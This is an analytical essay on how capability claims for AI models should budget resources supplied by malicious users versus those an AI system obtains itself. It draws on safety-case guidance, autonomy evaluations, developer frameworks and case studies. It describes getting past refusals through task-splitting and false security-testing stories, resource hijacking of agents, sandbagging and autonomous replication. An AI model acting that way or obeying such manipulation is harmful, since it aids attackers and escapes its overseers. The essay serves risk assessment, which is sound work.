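# Resources Supplied by a Malicious User and Resources an AI System Obtains Itself: Setting Budgets for Capability Claims

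## Why a claim about what an AI can do must say who supplies the resources

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can or cannot achieve a given result under stated conditions. Developers make such claims about dangerous results before they release a model, and governments and outside testers have to judge them. These conditions include the resources available for the attempt. It matters who supplies the resources as well as how much they supply, because a criminal with money starts with resources that an AI system acting by itself may first have to obtain.

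Suppose a released model cannot produce a particular harmful result, but could do so after further training on the right data, at a cost of 200,000 dollars. A well-funded criminal can pay for that training. A system acting alone doesn't have the money unless somebody gave it to the system. Before training can start, it has to earn or steal the money, persuade someone to hand it over, or find machines it can use without paying. The model can therefore produce the result with the criminal's funding, but a system acting alone can do so only if it can also get the money or the machines, which may be harder than everything that follows.

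### Models, fine-tuning and agents

In this field, a model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a written question, and produces an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. It consists mostly of weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in response to examples, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further.

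The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on chosen data, such as medical scans for a model that will read them. The 200,000 dollars in the example is less than a five-hundredth of what a leading system costs, so the criminal is paying for a small addition to something another party has already built.

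Whether the criminal can make that addition depends partly on the developer. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and recommends that developers test what deliberate retraining for harm would do before they release a model's weights. A user of a closed model sends requests to the developer's servers, and can fine-tune the model only if the developer offers that service or someone steals the weights.

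Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, more running time or fine-tuning. A tester who types one question and gets a poor answer has learned little about what the model can do. Elicitation matters more than it used to because, according to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training and from more computing power during use, while earlier gains came mostly from larger models. A model may also sandbag, which means performing below its ability on a test.

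An agent is a model joined to software that carries out actions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes four early agents built at METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. The basic loop has not changed much since. A program sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model replies with its next action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The program executes the action, adds the outcome to a running record and sends the whole record back to the model. Engineers call this program scaffolding. An agent can affect the world only through its scaffolding and whatever the scaffolding connects to, so a strong model with no internet connection and no accounts may be able to do very little.

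### Threat models and inability claims

A threat model describes how a harm could come about. The one in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) has three parts: a threat actor, a route to harm and a target. Its example is an AI system that helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. In its draft guide for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also wants a threat model to include the chain of tasks that leads to the harm and to note which tasks the model would help with. The guide attributes misuse risk partly to "malicious actors' motivations, resources, and constraints", which implies that testing the model alone cannot establish how dangerous it is.

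In a misuse threat model, a person directs the AI system and supplies it with resources. In an autonomy threat model, the system acts without human direction at the decisive steps and uses only the resources it has or can obtain. A threat can combine the two. For example, *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, mentions systems that might autonomously collaborate with people trying to build weapons of mass destruction.

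An inability claim is a claim that an AI system cannot do something. *Safety Cases* explains the idea with a robber and a diamond. One might believe the diamond is secure because the robber is in jail, or because this robber does not steal. An inability claim is like pointing out that the robber is an infant who cannot walk. Developers like such claims because, if they are true, nobody has to rely on the jail or the robber's character. They want these claims before release because published weights cannot be recalled. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reported that developers were then relying primarily on inability to argue that their systems could not cause catastrophe.

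Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 several developers had released models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The claim these developers could not make was about helping novices, and it leaves open what the same models could do with nobody helping them.

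The standard argument for inability in *Safety Cases* starts with a red team, people whose job is to attack the system. They work out strategies by which users or the AI system itself could cause an unacceptable outcome, then design proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that anyone able to carry out the real strategy should also be able to do. The developer must show that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on them, that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability, and that the system will keep failing as it learns or as others modify it. The developer must also show that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the people and systems it represents.

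This argument depends on resources at several points that are easy to miss. Someone has to decide how much fine-tuning is enough and how much modification to expect after release. Comparing the red team with malicious people requires "assessing their likely resources". The paper gives no matching instruction for the AI system, although the red team has to keep up with it too. A developer could therefore follow the whole procedure with a criminal's budget in mind and never consider what resources the system could obtain by itself.

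Some capability claims don't mention resources at all. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example claim that a system cannot do serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Taken literally, this covers modification by a state with its own chip factories. I doubt any developer of a strong general-purpose model could support such a claim.

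### Indirect capability and the need for a budget

Indirect capability means achieving a result by building a tool, or training another model, that does what the first model cannot. With unlimited resources, almost any model that can write code could build almost anything this way, since it could write the training program for a stronger model and keep trying until one worked. A claim that a model cannot do something is therefore meaningful only within a budget, which is a stated limit on the resources the attempt may use.

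In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues call the resources and opportunities available to a system its affordances. They distinguish what a system could do with any affordances at all (absolute capability), what it can do with those it has now (contextual capability), and what it could do with those it has or could eventually obtain (reachable capability). For example, if a model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, the addition is within its reachable capability because it can find a calculator page. These categories are harder to apply to a system that could rent machines and retrain itself, because Sharkey and colleagues hold that training changes absolute capability while affordances leave it constant, and here an affordance would lead to training.

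Kinniment and colleagues defined autonomous replication and adaptation as the ability to make money, turn it into computing power, install one's own weights on new machines and change strategy when one fails. They argued that once a system can do all this, it becomes much harder to set limits on its abilities, because thousands or millions of copies might run for years, fine-tune themselves and possibly train more advanced successors. The 2023 agents completed only the easiest of the twelve test tasks, so this was a warning about later systems. Their argument shows why an autonomy budget needs to cover both the resources available at the start (the endowment) and those the system obtains along the way (acquisition).

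### The kinds of resource

A budget has to cover more than money. At least eight kinds of resource can decide whether an attempt succeeds:

- Computing power, for training and for running the model. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) separates the computing power that an attacker spends on improving an agent beforehand from what the agent uses during the attack. The 200,000-dollar run belongs to the preparation.
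- Money, which buys many of the other items. A budget that lists 200,000 dollars and also the machines those dollars rent has counted the same resource twice.
- Data, including worked examples of the harmful task. These may be secret, or nobody may have made them yet.
- Skilled labour, such as an engineer who can rescue a failing training run or a biologist with laboratory experience.
- Access and credentials: an internet connection, a password, an account with a cloud company, entry to a laboratory. For some tasks Kinniment and colleagues handed their agents a cloud account, or an email account and a debit card, partly because the agents often failed to open accounts themselves.
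- Model weights. A system that runs on a company's servers does not thereby hold a copy of its own weights that it can move or retrain.
- Legal identity, for signing a lease, opening a bank account or passing a supplier's checks. An adult criminal normally has one, or knows somebody who does. An AI system has to borrow or fake one, or work through a person.
- Time, both for the work itself and before somebody notices and intervenes.

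A large amount of one resource does not always make up for a lack of another. A system with plenty of computing power may still fail because it has no laboratory or cannot pass an identity check. The resources available to a system can also change over time. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that advanced future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them further affordances.

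### The 2020 research agenda

The idea of setting limits for both kinds of actor is older than today's agents. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) described 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction. The fifth was bounded rationality, the study of what a reasoner can work out with limited computation. Critch and Krueger wanted upper and lower bounds on a system's abilities as a function of its available computation.

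One proposed use was to estimate an upper bound on malicious hackers' collective abilities, ideally from their total computing resources. This could help show whether they have the means to retrain a powerful AI system, reprogram it or otherwise break its security. Another proposed use was to predict the most that a group of AI systems could do with a given amount of computation, then cap their computation at a level that left humans sufficiently in control. The same kind of bound could help identify systems with enough computation to become "prepotent", Critch and Krueger's word for AI that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that humans could not stop.

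So the agenda contained a limit for the hostile human and a limit for the AI system, but it did not present them as two budgets for one capability claim. It also measured both mainly in computation, which leaves out most of the resources listed above, such as a gang's stolen passwords.

Critch and Krueger acknowledged that the mathematics was far off and that they knew of no satisfactory theory of rational thought under computational limits. One difficulty is that obeying the laws of probability itself takes computation. A reasoner should give two logically equivalent statements the same probability, but may need a great deal of computation to discover that they are equivalent. The best model they discussed, the logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues, came without upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do or useful estimates of the computation it would need for particular tasks.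 They added that a bound on what hackers can do would not protect against mistaken assumptions by a system's designers, which they considered the main source of real security breaches.

In a footnote, they also raised the problem of indirect capability. If System A builds System B, and B makes the Earth unsurvivable for humans, did A bring that about? They left the question open, but insisted that any scientific claim that a system will not bring about such conditions has to settle it. For an autonomy claim, the answer should probably be yes whenever A built B without human direction, using resources A held or obtained. Otherwise a system able to build a harmful successor could pass as harmless. A misuse claim is harder to settle, because the person who paid for B's training may have contributed more than A did. In that case, it helps to ask whether the person could have built B just as easily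 without A.

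## Sorting a scenario by who provides each resource

To judge how much of a harm a person made possible and how much an AI system did, an assessor needs a list of what each supplied. A resource table is a list with one line for each resource the scenario needs, giving the amount, the supplier and the evidence that the resource would be available.

The analyst lists the steps of a single scenario in order. For each step, a table records whatever the step would fail without, such as a machine, a password or an hour of an expert's attention, along with the amount in dollars, hours or a plain count, and who supplies it. The last column gives the evidence, which might be a price list, a test result or the record of a similar crime. If there is no evidence, the analyst keeps the line and writes "assumed" in that column so that others can challenge it.

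The table lists what the AI system needs to do its work. The work itself does not get a line, because it is the capability the claim is about.

### Who starts a scenario, who directs it and who supplies it

Who started a scenario, who directed it step by step, and who supplied each resource are separate questions. People often merge them when they say that an AI carried out an attack, or that criminals carried it out with AI.

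Suppose a thief steals a model's weights, retrains the model to ignore its safety training, tells it to make money and spread, and never contacts it again. The thief has supplied the weights and the retraining, but the system has to find money and machines for itself. Now suppose the thief also pays the cloud bill every month. In both cases a person started the scenario and nobody directs it, but in the second case the system doesn't have to earn anything. A test showing that the model cannot support itself, which would be reassuring in the first case, would therefore be irrelevant in the second.

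An AI system can also start a harmful project using only resources that people supplied. For example, a company's coding agent might begin a project that no person asked for, using machines and accounts the company gave it for ordinary work.

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues at METR defined autonomous replication and adaptation so that a system could qualify without being able to copy its weights out of the developer's computers or otherwise escape the developer's control. They left out escape deliberately, because the weights might leak or somebody might steal them, and the system might then already have them. The definition therefore allows another party to supply the weights, but the system still has to find money and computing power itself.

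The testers also supplied willingness. Developers had trained the underlying models to refuse unethical requests, and the agents sometimes refused parts of a task. A human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and the agent usually carried on. In one run of a phishing task, the overseer did this ten times, or for about 6% of the agent's actions. The substitution made sense because Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure ability rather than inclination. But willingness needs its own line in a resource table, because a malicious user has to supply it, through retraining or a convincing lie, whereas an autonomy scenario usually assumes the system is already willing.

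In 2024 METR, formerly ARC Evals, published an example protocol for testing autonomy. The protocol set a token budget for each test task and was meant to detect systems that could carry out substantial harmful tasks from end to end without humans being the bottleneck. A system still counted if a human was the "initial instigator", for instance by stealing the weights and fine-tuning the model to do harm. It also counted if people helped it, provided it had hired or manipulated them itself.

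Both documents considered the possibility of stolen weights. In a real espionage campaign in 2025, in which a model did most of the work, the attackers didn't need to steal weights because they had accounts with the developer. They made the main decisions themselves.

### The four suppliers

Each line of a resource table should name one of four suppliers:

- A malicious user, who provides the resource for the purpose of the harm. This covers money, custom software, retraining and the user's own expertise.
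- A legitimate developer or customer, who gave the system the resource for other work. An agent that maintains a company's software may already have a server, an email account and permission to spend money.
- The system itself, by acquisition. It might earn money, rent a machine or persuade somebody to give it a password.
- A third party whose resource somebody uses without consent, such as the owner of a hacked computer.

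The entry for a stolen resource, such as a password, should name both its owner and whoever took it. "Third party, taken by the user" counts towards the malicious user's budget, because the system doesn't need to be able to steal a password the user has already stolen. "Third party, taken by the system" is acquisition, and counts towards the budget for a system acting alone. An entry that reads only "third party" doesn't show whose ability the scenario depends on.

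A resource's category also depends on when the agent gets it. A server the agent can use at the start is part of its endowment. If the agent persuades its owner to provide a second server halfway through, that server is an acquisition, even though the same person provided both.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

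An operator began by entering a target. The group's software divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone, and passed them to separate instances of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. It later collected passwords and certificates, worked out which systems they opened, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

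Human operators approved the move from looking around to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to get further, and the final choice of data to take. These approvals took little time. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

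| Resource | Amount | Supplier | Evidence from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | About 30 organisations | Malicious user | Operators entered a target to begin each campaign |
| Scaffolding | One custom attack framework | Malicious user | Description of its design |
| Hacking tools | Standard open-source programs | Malicious user | Very little custom malware |
| Machines to run the tools | Dedicated testing systems, no number published | Malicious user | The framework sent commands to them |
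| Human supervision | 10–20% of total effort | Malicious user | Estimate of the operators' direct involvement |
| Willingness | A false story about defensive testing | Malicious user | Account of the role-play |
| The model and the computing power to run it | Thousands of requests at peak | Legitimate developer, for other work | Claude usage data |
| Credentials inside the targets' networks | No number published | Third parties, taken by the system with the user's approval | Account of the intrusions |

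Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work alone, but it obtained only one of the eight resources in the table. Without the operators, it would have had no targets, attack framework or machines to run the tools on. People also directed the decisive steps, so this was misuse.

The entries for the malicious user are minimums, because Anthropic could see what the group did with Claude but not its salaries or any work it did elsewhere. The operators also had to check Claude's results carefully, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. An attacker who couldn't tell good results from bad would have achieved less with the same model.

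Anthropic concluded that less experienced and less well-resourced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale, partly because the tools were ordinary. The table only partly supports this. The tools were free, but Anthropic also called the group well-resourced, and the group had built the framework that connected those tools to the model. A poorer group would need to build or obtain a similar framework. If somebody released a working one, the table's entry for the framework would shrink to the effort of downloading it, and the same model would become useful to many more attackers.

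### The Binance theft

Attackers stole about 6.3 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The attackers spent about five months preparing, and the resources they used included an AI tool belonging to Binance.

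*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) recounts the attack based on Binance's own investigation. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered version of a common developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, they approached a second engineer through a recruitment site, posing as a fictitious company. This engineer downloaded a coding "assignment" onto a work computer, and the file installed malware.

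On 20 October the attackers used this computer and Binance's internal AI tool to compromise the machines of two more employees, including the engineer from June. On that engineer's new machine they found a token that allowed its holder to deploy software. Nine days later they used the token to run the script that emptied the wallets.

| Resource | Amount | Supplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | A tampered developer tool, then a previously unknown program | Malicious user | Binance's investigation, in Muncaster |
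| A fake employer | Invented staff and several interviews | Malicious user | Constantin |
| Preparation time | About five months | Malicious user | First infection in June, theft on 29 October |
| Knowledge of the wallet team | Roles of one engineer and colleagues | Third party, taken by the user | The June infection |
| Engineers' computers | Three | Third party, taken by the user | Binance's investigation |
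| An internal AI tool and its access | One tool, which helped the attackers reach two of those computers | Third party, taken by the user | Binance's investigation |
| Permission to deploy software | One token | Third party, taken by the user | Binance's investigation |

The attackers also had time on the day of the attack. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that they were still removing cryptocurrency nearly four hours after the first transfer. An attacker can't secure those hours in advance, so an assessor has to estimate them from how quickly the victim is likely to respond.

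Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hack was new because the victim, not the attacker, had AI. The other steps were a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said. The theft is therefore weak evidence about what AI models can do, but better evidence about where a malicious user's resources can come from. An assessor who counted only the AI services that criminals could buy would have missed the victim's system, the only AI known to have played a part.

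The supplier listed for that tool's access also depends on the scenario. Binance had given the tool its access for ordinary work. In this theft, outsiders used the tool without Binance's consent, so the misuse table lists the supplier as "third party, taken by the user". If the tool had acted against Binance with no outsider involved, the autonomy table would list "legitimate customer, for other work", and the access would belong to the system's endowment.

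### Agents that spend their owners' resources

The Binance attackers had to break into a computer before they could use the company's AI tool. In some cases an outsider may only need to ask. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what it calls resource hijacking, in which an attacker induces somebody else's agent to use a valuable resource for the attacker's benefit, without the attacker ever receiving the resource itself. For example, an agent might refuse to hand over the login for a server but agree to train the attacker's model on that server.

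Their benchmark contains 300 scenarios and 900 attack requests, divided among six categories of resource:

- material resources, such as processors and storage;
- conditions, meaning credentials and permissions;
- energy, meaning quotas, budgets and running time;
- social and symbolic resources, such as an official account or a trusted identity;
- information and knowledge, such as private code;
- interaction, meaning channels such as company email and approval procedures.

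These categories overlap heavily with the kinds of resource a budget should cover. Model weights and skilled labour have no category of their own. Interaction is a useful addition because an agent that can post in a company's approval channel may be able to achieve things that money could not buy.

Zeng and colleagues ran the requests against four models, in versions dated from April to September 2026, inside a simulated workplace that recorded each agent's actions. The agents were fairly good at refusing to hand over resources or control of them, but much worse at checking whose work they were doing. Depending on the model, 70.0 to 89.6% of the hijacking attempts succeeded, compared with 3.4 to 7.6% of direct requests for the same resource or the means to control it.

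Zeng and colleagues also tried this on agents they had deployed themselves in real chat services. One used its paid access to a model to run an evaluation for the attacker, and another fine-tuned a model on its owner's processors. An assessor might price fine-tuning at 200,000 dollars and count it in the budget of a rich criminal. The experiment shows that someone other than the malicious user may pay for it, though not that anyone could get a run of that size free. In the benchmark, each agent received one message and had five minutes, and scripts stood in for the real resources.

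Fixed rules settled the clear cases and a language model judged the rest. Only verdicts that an agent had behaved safely got a second check, which may have pushed the success rates up. Gemini-3.5-Flash had the lowest rate, but not because it was more cautious. Of the failed attacks on it, 83.3% failed because the agent never used the resource, and only 4.8% failed because it objected or asked for confirmation.

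Zeng and colleagues built a check that compares the requester's verified identity with a fixed list of permissions before the agent starts work. In one set-up, it cut the attacks' success rate from 84.1% to 23.6% and barely changed the agent's success on legitimate tasks. So when a table includes resources reached through other people's agents, the evidence column should list the protections those agents are likely to have.

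A language model wrote the attack requests in this benchmark, which suggests that an AI system acting alone could write them too. In that scenario, the entry would change to "third party, taken by the system".

### Rules for hard cases

When an agent hires people, their labour counts as an acquisition if the agent found them, told them what to do and paid them. This follows the ARC Evals protocol, which treated hired help as part of the system's autonomy. The money used to pay them may have come from someone else, so the table should show its source. If the people learn what the project is for and start making the important decisions, they are directing the scenario, and what they knowingly contribute belongs under "malicious user".

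Seed money counts as supplied by whoever gave it, and any growth counts as acquired by the system. If a user gives an agent 5,000 dollars and the agent trades its way to the 200,000 needed for a training run, the user supplied 5,000 dollars and the system acquired 195,000. The entry for the 5,000 dollars should identify the supplier as either a malicious user or a customer who wanted a trading agent. Going through the scenario again without the gift shows how much it mattered. If the agent could have earned its first 5,000 dollars from nothing, the gift only saved time. Otherwise, the claim about a system acting alone has to state that somebody provided the starting money.

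A person who is deceived into helping is a third party, and the deceiver counts as having taken the resource. The Binance engineer who downloaded the fake assignment did not consent to supply the attackers with a computer. When an AI system does the deceiving, the person is still a third party, but the resource counts as one the system acquired. Someone who suspects the truth and helps anyway is harder to classify. It is safest to run the scenario both with and without that person's help, since a plan that depends on a willing accomplice may fail if none can be found.

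Counting a resource twice makes an attempt look better supplied than it is. An assessor might list both a sum of money and the machines it will rent. The same mistake can happen in testing, when a tester gives an agent a debit card, the agent rents a server with it, and the assessor records the server as proof that the agent can obtain computing power. The agent has shown that it can spend money, but the tester supplied that money. These errors usually exaggerate the danger, and may lead a developer to restrict a model without good reason.

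Leaving a resource out of both budgets is worse, because it can make a false inability claim look sound. For example, a company's agent might be able to run jobs on a large cluster of processors. The team assessing misuse ignores the cluster because criminals don't own it. The team assessing autonomy ignores it because the company owns it and the system does not. Each team concludes that a harmful training run would exceed its budget, although an outsider could ask the agent to start one, or the agent could start one unprompted. The teams can catch this error by comparing their tables line by line and explaining why any resource the agent can reach is missing from both budgets.

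## Choosing a budget for a malicious user

To set a misuse budget, a developer can name the actor, list the actor's resources, work out how much elicitation those resources allow, and add a margin for falling prices and better methods. Testers then put at least that much effort into trying to get the harmful result from the model. Without a stated budget, the test reflects whatever resources the team happened to have, perhaps three engineers for a month, and nobody can tell which malicious users have fewer resources than that.

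### Naming the actor

The description of a malicious user has to be narrow enough to exclude some actors, since "a criminal" could be a teenager or a cartel. NIST recommends writing threat profiles before training a model, using real data, case studies or expert opinion. It notes that one capability may need several profiles because, for example, a criminal organisation and a nation state might use automated discovery of software weaknesses in different ways. It also recommends considering how many such actors may exist, and how willing and able they are to cause harm. Its recommendations on profiles and testing, in the second draft of January 2025, don't specify amounts of money or labour.

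The large developers specify which malicious users they have in mind in the frameworks that define dangerous levels of capability. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree, to make or obtain known kinds of weapon and use them. It reaches the higher one if a well-resourced team could use it to develop a novel weapon, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could otherwise do the work. Anthropic's example of such a team has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes.

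At the higher threshold, the actor has money, staff and a laboratory and lacks only a world-leading specialist, so the question is whether the model can substitute for one. At the lower threshold, the actor has much less, and the model has to provide most of what a scientific training would.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts capabilities into tiers. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May and said that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remained the foundation for managing its most serious risks. In the newer framework, the middle tier for biological and chemical threats concerns novices who make known threats, where a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The top tier concerns an expert who develops a novel threat, or a model that completes the work through connected equipment without human help. For cyberattacks, the middle tier concerns a "small organization"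 whose operational bottlenecks the model removes.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) uses the phrase "low to medium resourced actors" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but doesn't specify an actor in its threshold for cyberattacks.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers gives the most exact published description of a hostile group. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the signatories, who can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, applies to the most advanced models. Its glossary describes attackers "roughly comparable to ten experienced, professional individuals in cybersecurity", who spend several months and up to 1 million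 euros on one operation.

| Framework and harm | People and skill | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | No figure | No figure |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A team with support from recent PhDs | Millions of dollars | No figure |
| OpenAI, known biological or chemical threats | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | No figure | No figure |
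| OpenAI, novel biological or chemical threats | An expert | No figure | No figure |
| OpenAI, scaled-up cyberattacks | Small organisations | No figure | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, chemical to nuclear threats | "Low to medium resourced actors" | No figure | No figure |
| EU Code, theft of a model | About ten experienced cybersecurity professionals | Up to 1 million euros | Several months |

A tester could start planning from the last row, but one working from "small organisations" would have to invent the numbers. A group of four with a rented office would need a very different test from a company of fifty. The developers may have figures for internal use, but an outsider cannot tell from these thresholds whether a given test was big enough.

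The frameworks also differ over what the actor would have without the model. For a novice, OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and NIST tells developers to compare with whatever threat actors can already get. These baselines are used to measure how much difference the model makes, but the test budget should include everything the actor could use today, including other companies' models.

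### The EU's elicitation rule and its million-euro attacker

The Code's Appendix 3.2 comes close to requiring a misuse budget. Signatories have to elicit a model's abilities with at least state-of-the-art techniques, such as better prompts and fine-tuning. These techniques must minimise the risk that testers miss an ability and the risk that the model deceives them during the test. At a minimum, evaluators must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the scenario and match the setting in which they expect people to use the model, for instance by giving it the same tools.

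The developer writes the scenarios that determine which actors count as relevant. If a scenario is about a lone science graduate, the developer's evaluators satisfy the matching rule by doing what the graduate could do. The state-of-the-art requirement still applies and may require more, but it covers how good the techniques must be and doesn't specify how much labour or computing power to use. The developer must describe its elicitation in a report to the EU's AI Office, so officials can at least question the choice of a weak actor.

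The Code's million-euro attackers are not part of this rule. They appear in the glossary under "non-state external threats", a term the Code uses to specify which thieves signatories should protect their models against. By definition, these attackers also have major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks and no existing access to the company.

The same group has the wrong skills for many elicitation scenarios, even though it is the only one with numbers and several companies have already agreed to defend themselves against it. Ten people who break into networks for a living may know nothing about growing a virus or rescuing a failed training run. The group's elicitation budget is also larger for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because if it has to steal the model first, it has to spend part of its million on the theft and has less left for getting dangerous work out of the model.

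Evaluators may have less time than the people they imitate. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, whereas four months contain about 85 business days. Extra staff can supply the missing labour but can't fully replace the missing time, because each experiment depends on the results of the one before. Where appropriate, the Code gives evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so unlike criminals, they need not spend weeks getting round its refusals. NIST suggests similar ways to make up for a red team's limited resources, such as giving it more access to the model or dividing a hard task into smaller pieces.

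The Code does not specify how much money or computing power testers should assume a model could obtain by itself. It lists loss of control and self-replication among the risks that developers must assess, includes access to tools and computing power among the sources of risk, and classes a model that copies its own weights out of the company as an insider threat. Matching tests to the expected setting accounts for the tools that a customer provides, which are part of the system's endowment, but not for anything the system acquires later.

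### Listing what the actor has

Once the evaluator has named the actor, six budget entries are enough to plan a test: money, people, skill, data, access and time. Most groups will buy computing power with the money, so it needs a separate entry here only if the actor already owns machines.

The money entry should cover what the group would spend on this operation, which may be far less than it owns. People and skill need separate entries because ten helpers who can follow instructions cannot replace one who can find out why a training run failed. The data entry should record who holds any worked examples and whether anyone in the group could tell a correct example from a wrong one. The time entry depends on how easily others could discover the work, so a group that has to keep a laboratory secret may have less time than one renting processors.

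NIST acknowledges that developers may be unable to simulate a malicious actor's time, infrastructure or rare expertise, and that a fully realistic imitation could be dangerous or unethical. A developer can still list these resources in the budget. If the actor has a biologist with ten years' laboratory experience and the test team has none, the budget shows the gap. NIST recommends accounting for such gaps when interpreting the results.

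### Turning resources into elicitation effort

The user's access to the model determines how useful the other entries in the budget are. A person with an ordinary account can repeat a request only as often as the developer allows, and the developer may notice and close the account. Someone with the weights has no such limits and can also train away the model's refusals.

Testers can then convert the remaining entries into quantities they can reproduce. Money becomes GPU-hours (one specialised processor running for one hour) and a number of attempts at the task. People and skill become weeks of competent work on prompts, scaffolding and training. Data becomes a number of reliable examples, and time limits how many rounds of trial and correction the group can complete.

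Attempts are the easiest of these to underestimate. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets companies' reported methods beside the Code's elicitation rule. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, it records flexible limits on text length in cyber tests and "pass@5" results in some tests on chemical to nuclear threats. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

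1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a model solves a task in 1% of attempts, it has a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 99.3% chance in 500. A well-funded attacker can easily afford 500 attempts at most tasks on a computer. A tester who stops at five would probably report that the model can't do the task.

The 500 attempts are useful only to someone who can recognise the successful one. An attacker breaking into a server finds out at once whether the code worked. Someone following instructions for a biological procedure may need weeks of laboratory work to discover that a step was wrong, and could not test 500 versions. So the number of attempts in the budget depends on the price of running the model, the actor's skill, and how quickly they can tell whether an attempt worked.

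Attempts may also fail for a shared reason. If the model lacks knowledge that the task requires, the five-hundredth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first, and the formula will greatly overstate the attacker's chances. Fine-tuning on data that contains the missing knowledge may then help more than further attempts.

### A million euros, worked through

If the Code's ten professionals already have the weights, work for four months and cost 10,000 euros a month each, their wages come to 10 × 4 × 10,000 = 400,000 euros. That leaves 600,000 euros for computing. At an assumed price of 3 euros per GPU-hour, this is enough for 200,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 70 GPUs running day and night for the four months.

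If each processor performs 400 trillion calculations a second in practice, the group's 200,000 processor-hours amount to about 2.9 × 10²³ calculations. That is about 3% of the 10²⁵ calculations above which the AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the most closely regulated class, so the group could not train a leading model from scratch. It could pay for about three of the 200,000-dollar training runs described earlier, which leaves room for two failed attempts.

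Small changes to the assumptions move the result a long way.

| Version of the example | Wages (euros) | Left for computing (euros) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people, four months | 400,000 | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| Ten people working for a share of the proceeds | 0 | 1,000,000 | 333,000 |
| Wages twice as high | 800,000 | 200,000 | 67,000 |
| Eight months instead of four | 800,000 | 200,000 | 67,000 |
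| Three people instead of ten | 120,000 | 880,000 | 293,000 |
| Computing at 1.50 euros per GPU-hour | 400,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 |

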